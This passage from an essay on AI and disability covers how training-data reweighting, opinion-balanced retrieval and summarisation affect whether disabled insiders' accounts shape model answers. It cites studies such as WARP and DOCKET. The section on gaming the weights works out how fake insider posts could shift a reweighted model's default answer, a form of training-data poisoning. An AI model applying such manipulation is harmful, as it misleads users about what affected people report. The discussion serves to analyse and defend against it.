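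Real testimony would probably have a weaker effect, because insiders disagree. Replacing some of the training replies with replies from another belief made the result less specific to the original belief than replacing them with neutral replies did. Fine-tuning an assistant on despairing forum posts might also make it less willing to answer unrelated questions, such as ones about geography. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the "capable" ones, on factual questions that both versions could answer.

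### Retrieving views that searches bury

Retrieval avoids the drawbacks of repetition, since a document needs to appear in the prompt only once. Most search systems rank documents by how closely they match the question, which can leave out a minority view entirely. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. If the search returns mostly reviews from satisfied guests, the summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the noise.

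Their method sorts opinions into seven levels, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and picks documents whose spread of opinions matches a target. It measures the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance,

W₁ = Σ |F(s) − G(s)| · Δs,

where F and G are the shares of opinions at or below level s in the selected documents and in the target, and Δs is the gap between levels. Mistaking strong praise for strong criticism therefore costs more than mistaking it for mild praise. If the first search finds too few documents at some level, the system searches again for that level. On reviews of hotels and cars and posts by online sellers, the versions suited to each collection cut the mismatch by at least 43%. When five language models compared answers based on five documents each, one version won 51 comparisons with ordinary search, lost eight and tied 97.

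By default, the target is the spread of opinions in the collection. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) answer the objection that such systems would amplify fringe views by arguing that each view should appear in proportion to how common it is. Their system brought the retrieved documents 18% to 48% closer to the collection's balance, but matching frequency gives insider accounts no extra weight. If outsiders wrote 99% of the documents about a condition, a perfectly proportional search would return almost nothing by insiders.

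Thakur and colleagues' method can also take its target from an outside source, such as a survey. A developer could set the target using disabled people's own ratings of their lives, so that the answer reflects what insiders report even where they have written little. Of the approaches in these studies, this is the most direct way to keep the volume of text from determining the answer.

Matching opinions does not guarantee that the speakers are insiders, however. Suppose a system selects 20 of the thousand documents and aims for half of them to say "good". Insiders wrote only nine of the 108 documents that say so, so ten chosen at random would include fewer than one by an insider on average, and the answer would rest mostly on outsiders' opinions. The system would have to set a target for speakers as well. Agrawal and colleagues' system could in principle do this, because it records some details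 about authors and whether a statement rests on personal experience. In their test on sellers' posts, though, the documents it retrieved covered 13% fewer categories of business size and 7% fewer categories of seller experience than those from ordinary search. Coverage improved only among documents about the subject of the question.

### What a summary leaves out

A model can retrieve an insider's account and still leave it out of the summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well 18 models included minority opinions when summarising 1,000 people's views on a question. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person's opinion. In summaries of views on US tariff policy, scores were up to 0.08 lower for people who thought their opinion differed from most Americans' than for everyone else. The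 gap was about 0.02 when the question was how AI had changed people's lives.

The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content. These scored 0.03 lower on average for tariffs and 0.04 lower for AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gaps. But the gaps are small, and the scoring model's ratings correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48.

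Fewer than 10% of the people in either minority group were also in the other. One person who felt in the minority wrote about using AI to talk about post-traumatic stress, a fairly common kind of answer. Another, who did not feel in the minority, gave the unusual answer of using it to brew kombucha. Insiders could be in either group or neither, so a system that looks for rare opinions would miss a disabled person with first-hand knowledge who says something ordinary.

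Models also seldom argue from experience when they write public comments. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) compared public comments on 558 proposed US regulations with comments that models wrote about the same proposals. Arguments from experience made up 5.8% of people's claims and 0.8% of GPT-5 mini's, while procedural arguments made up 15.7% of people's claims and 60.3% of GPT-5 mini's. Most of the models agreed more often with government commenters than with any other group.

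Neither asking models to write as particular kinds of commenter nor giving them retrieved material closed the gap in content. The retrieved material was studies, statutes and other facts extracted from past comments, so this was a poor test of whether retrieved testimony would help.

### Who sets the weights, and who games them

Any weight reflects somebody's judgement about whose writing matters. Wei and colleagues make this point about the Pile, whose creators decided that Wikipedia deserved up to three copies. A weight of 1 is no more neutral, since it keeps whatever balance the web and the developer's filters produce. But a developer who adjusts the weights until the model gives a preferred answer is no longer learning from insiders. It would be more defensible to set the weights beforehand, using evidence about how reliable each group is on a subject, then publish them and apply them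 equally to happy and unhappy insiders. Disabled people should have a say in the weights, though they would not all choose the same ones.

Heavy weights also give people more incentive to fake insider posts. At a weight of 99, ten fake insider posts that say "poor" would lower the default from 50% to 33%. Without reweighting, they would lower it by about a tenth of a percentage point. If the insiders' total share is fixed at half, ten fake posts that say "good" would raise the default to only 52.5%, instead of 67%. But ten that say "poor" would lower it to 27.5%, instead of 33%, because they displace real insiders.

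Public consultations already face the problem of copied submissions. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on one proposal, many of them from organised campaigns that supplied the text. Spangher and colleagues group nearly identical comments and analyse one from each group. Doing the same with insider accounts would stop a copied post from counting as many insiders, but it would miss reworded copies. It could also count many real people as one if they signed the same letter because they agreed with it.

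Weighting can also correct too far, because a weight applies to everything in a document. A memoir's mistaken claim about a drug dose would count 99 times, as would its account of daily life. Developers could limit this by weighting each passage by subject, or by using retrieval to favour insiders only on questions they know best.

Greedy decoding can make the correction abrupt. In the thousand-document example, it always answers "poor" at a weight of 80, where "good" has a probability of 45.8%, and always answers "good" at a weight of 120, where that probability is 53.8%. A developer who tested only the most likely answer would see no benefit from reweighting until the answer reversed. The new answer would then leave out the view of insiders who describe a poor quality of life, and of the outsiders who agree with them.
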